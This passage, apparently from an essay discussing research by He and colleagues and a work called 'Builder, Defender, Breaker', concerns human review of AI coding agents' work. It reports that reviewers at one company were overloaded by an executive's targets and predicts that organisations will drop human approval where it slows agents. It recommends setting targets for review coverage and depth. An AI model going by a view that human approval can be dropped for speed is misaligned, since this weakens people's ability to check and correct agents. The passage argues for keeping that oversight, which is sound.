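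These options support the reply that people, not models, decide how much harm a failure can do. But the person who decides is often not the one who checks the work. At the company He and colleagues studied, an executive set the target and the reviewers had to review twice as many pull requests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that organisations will remove human approval wherever it holds up a much faster agent. To prevent this, He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes don't need a person's approval.
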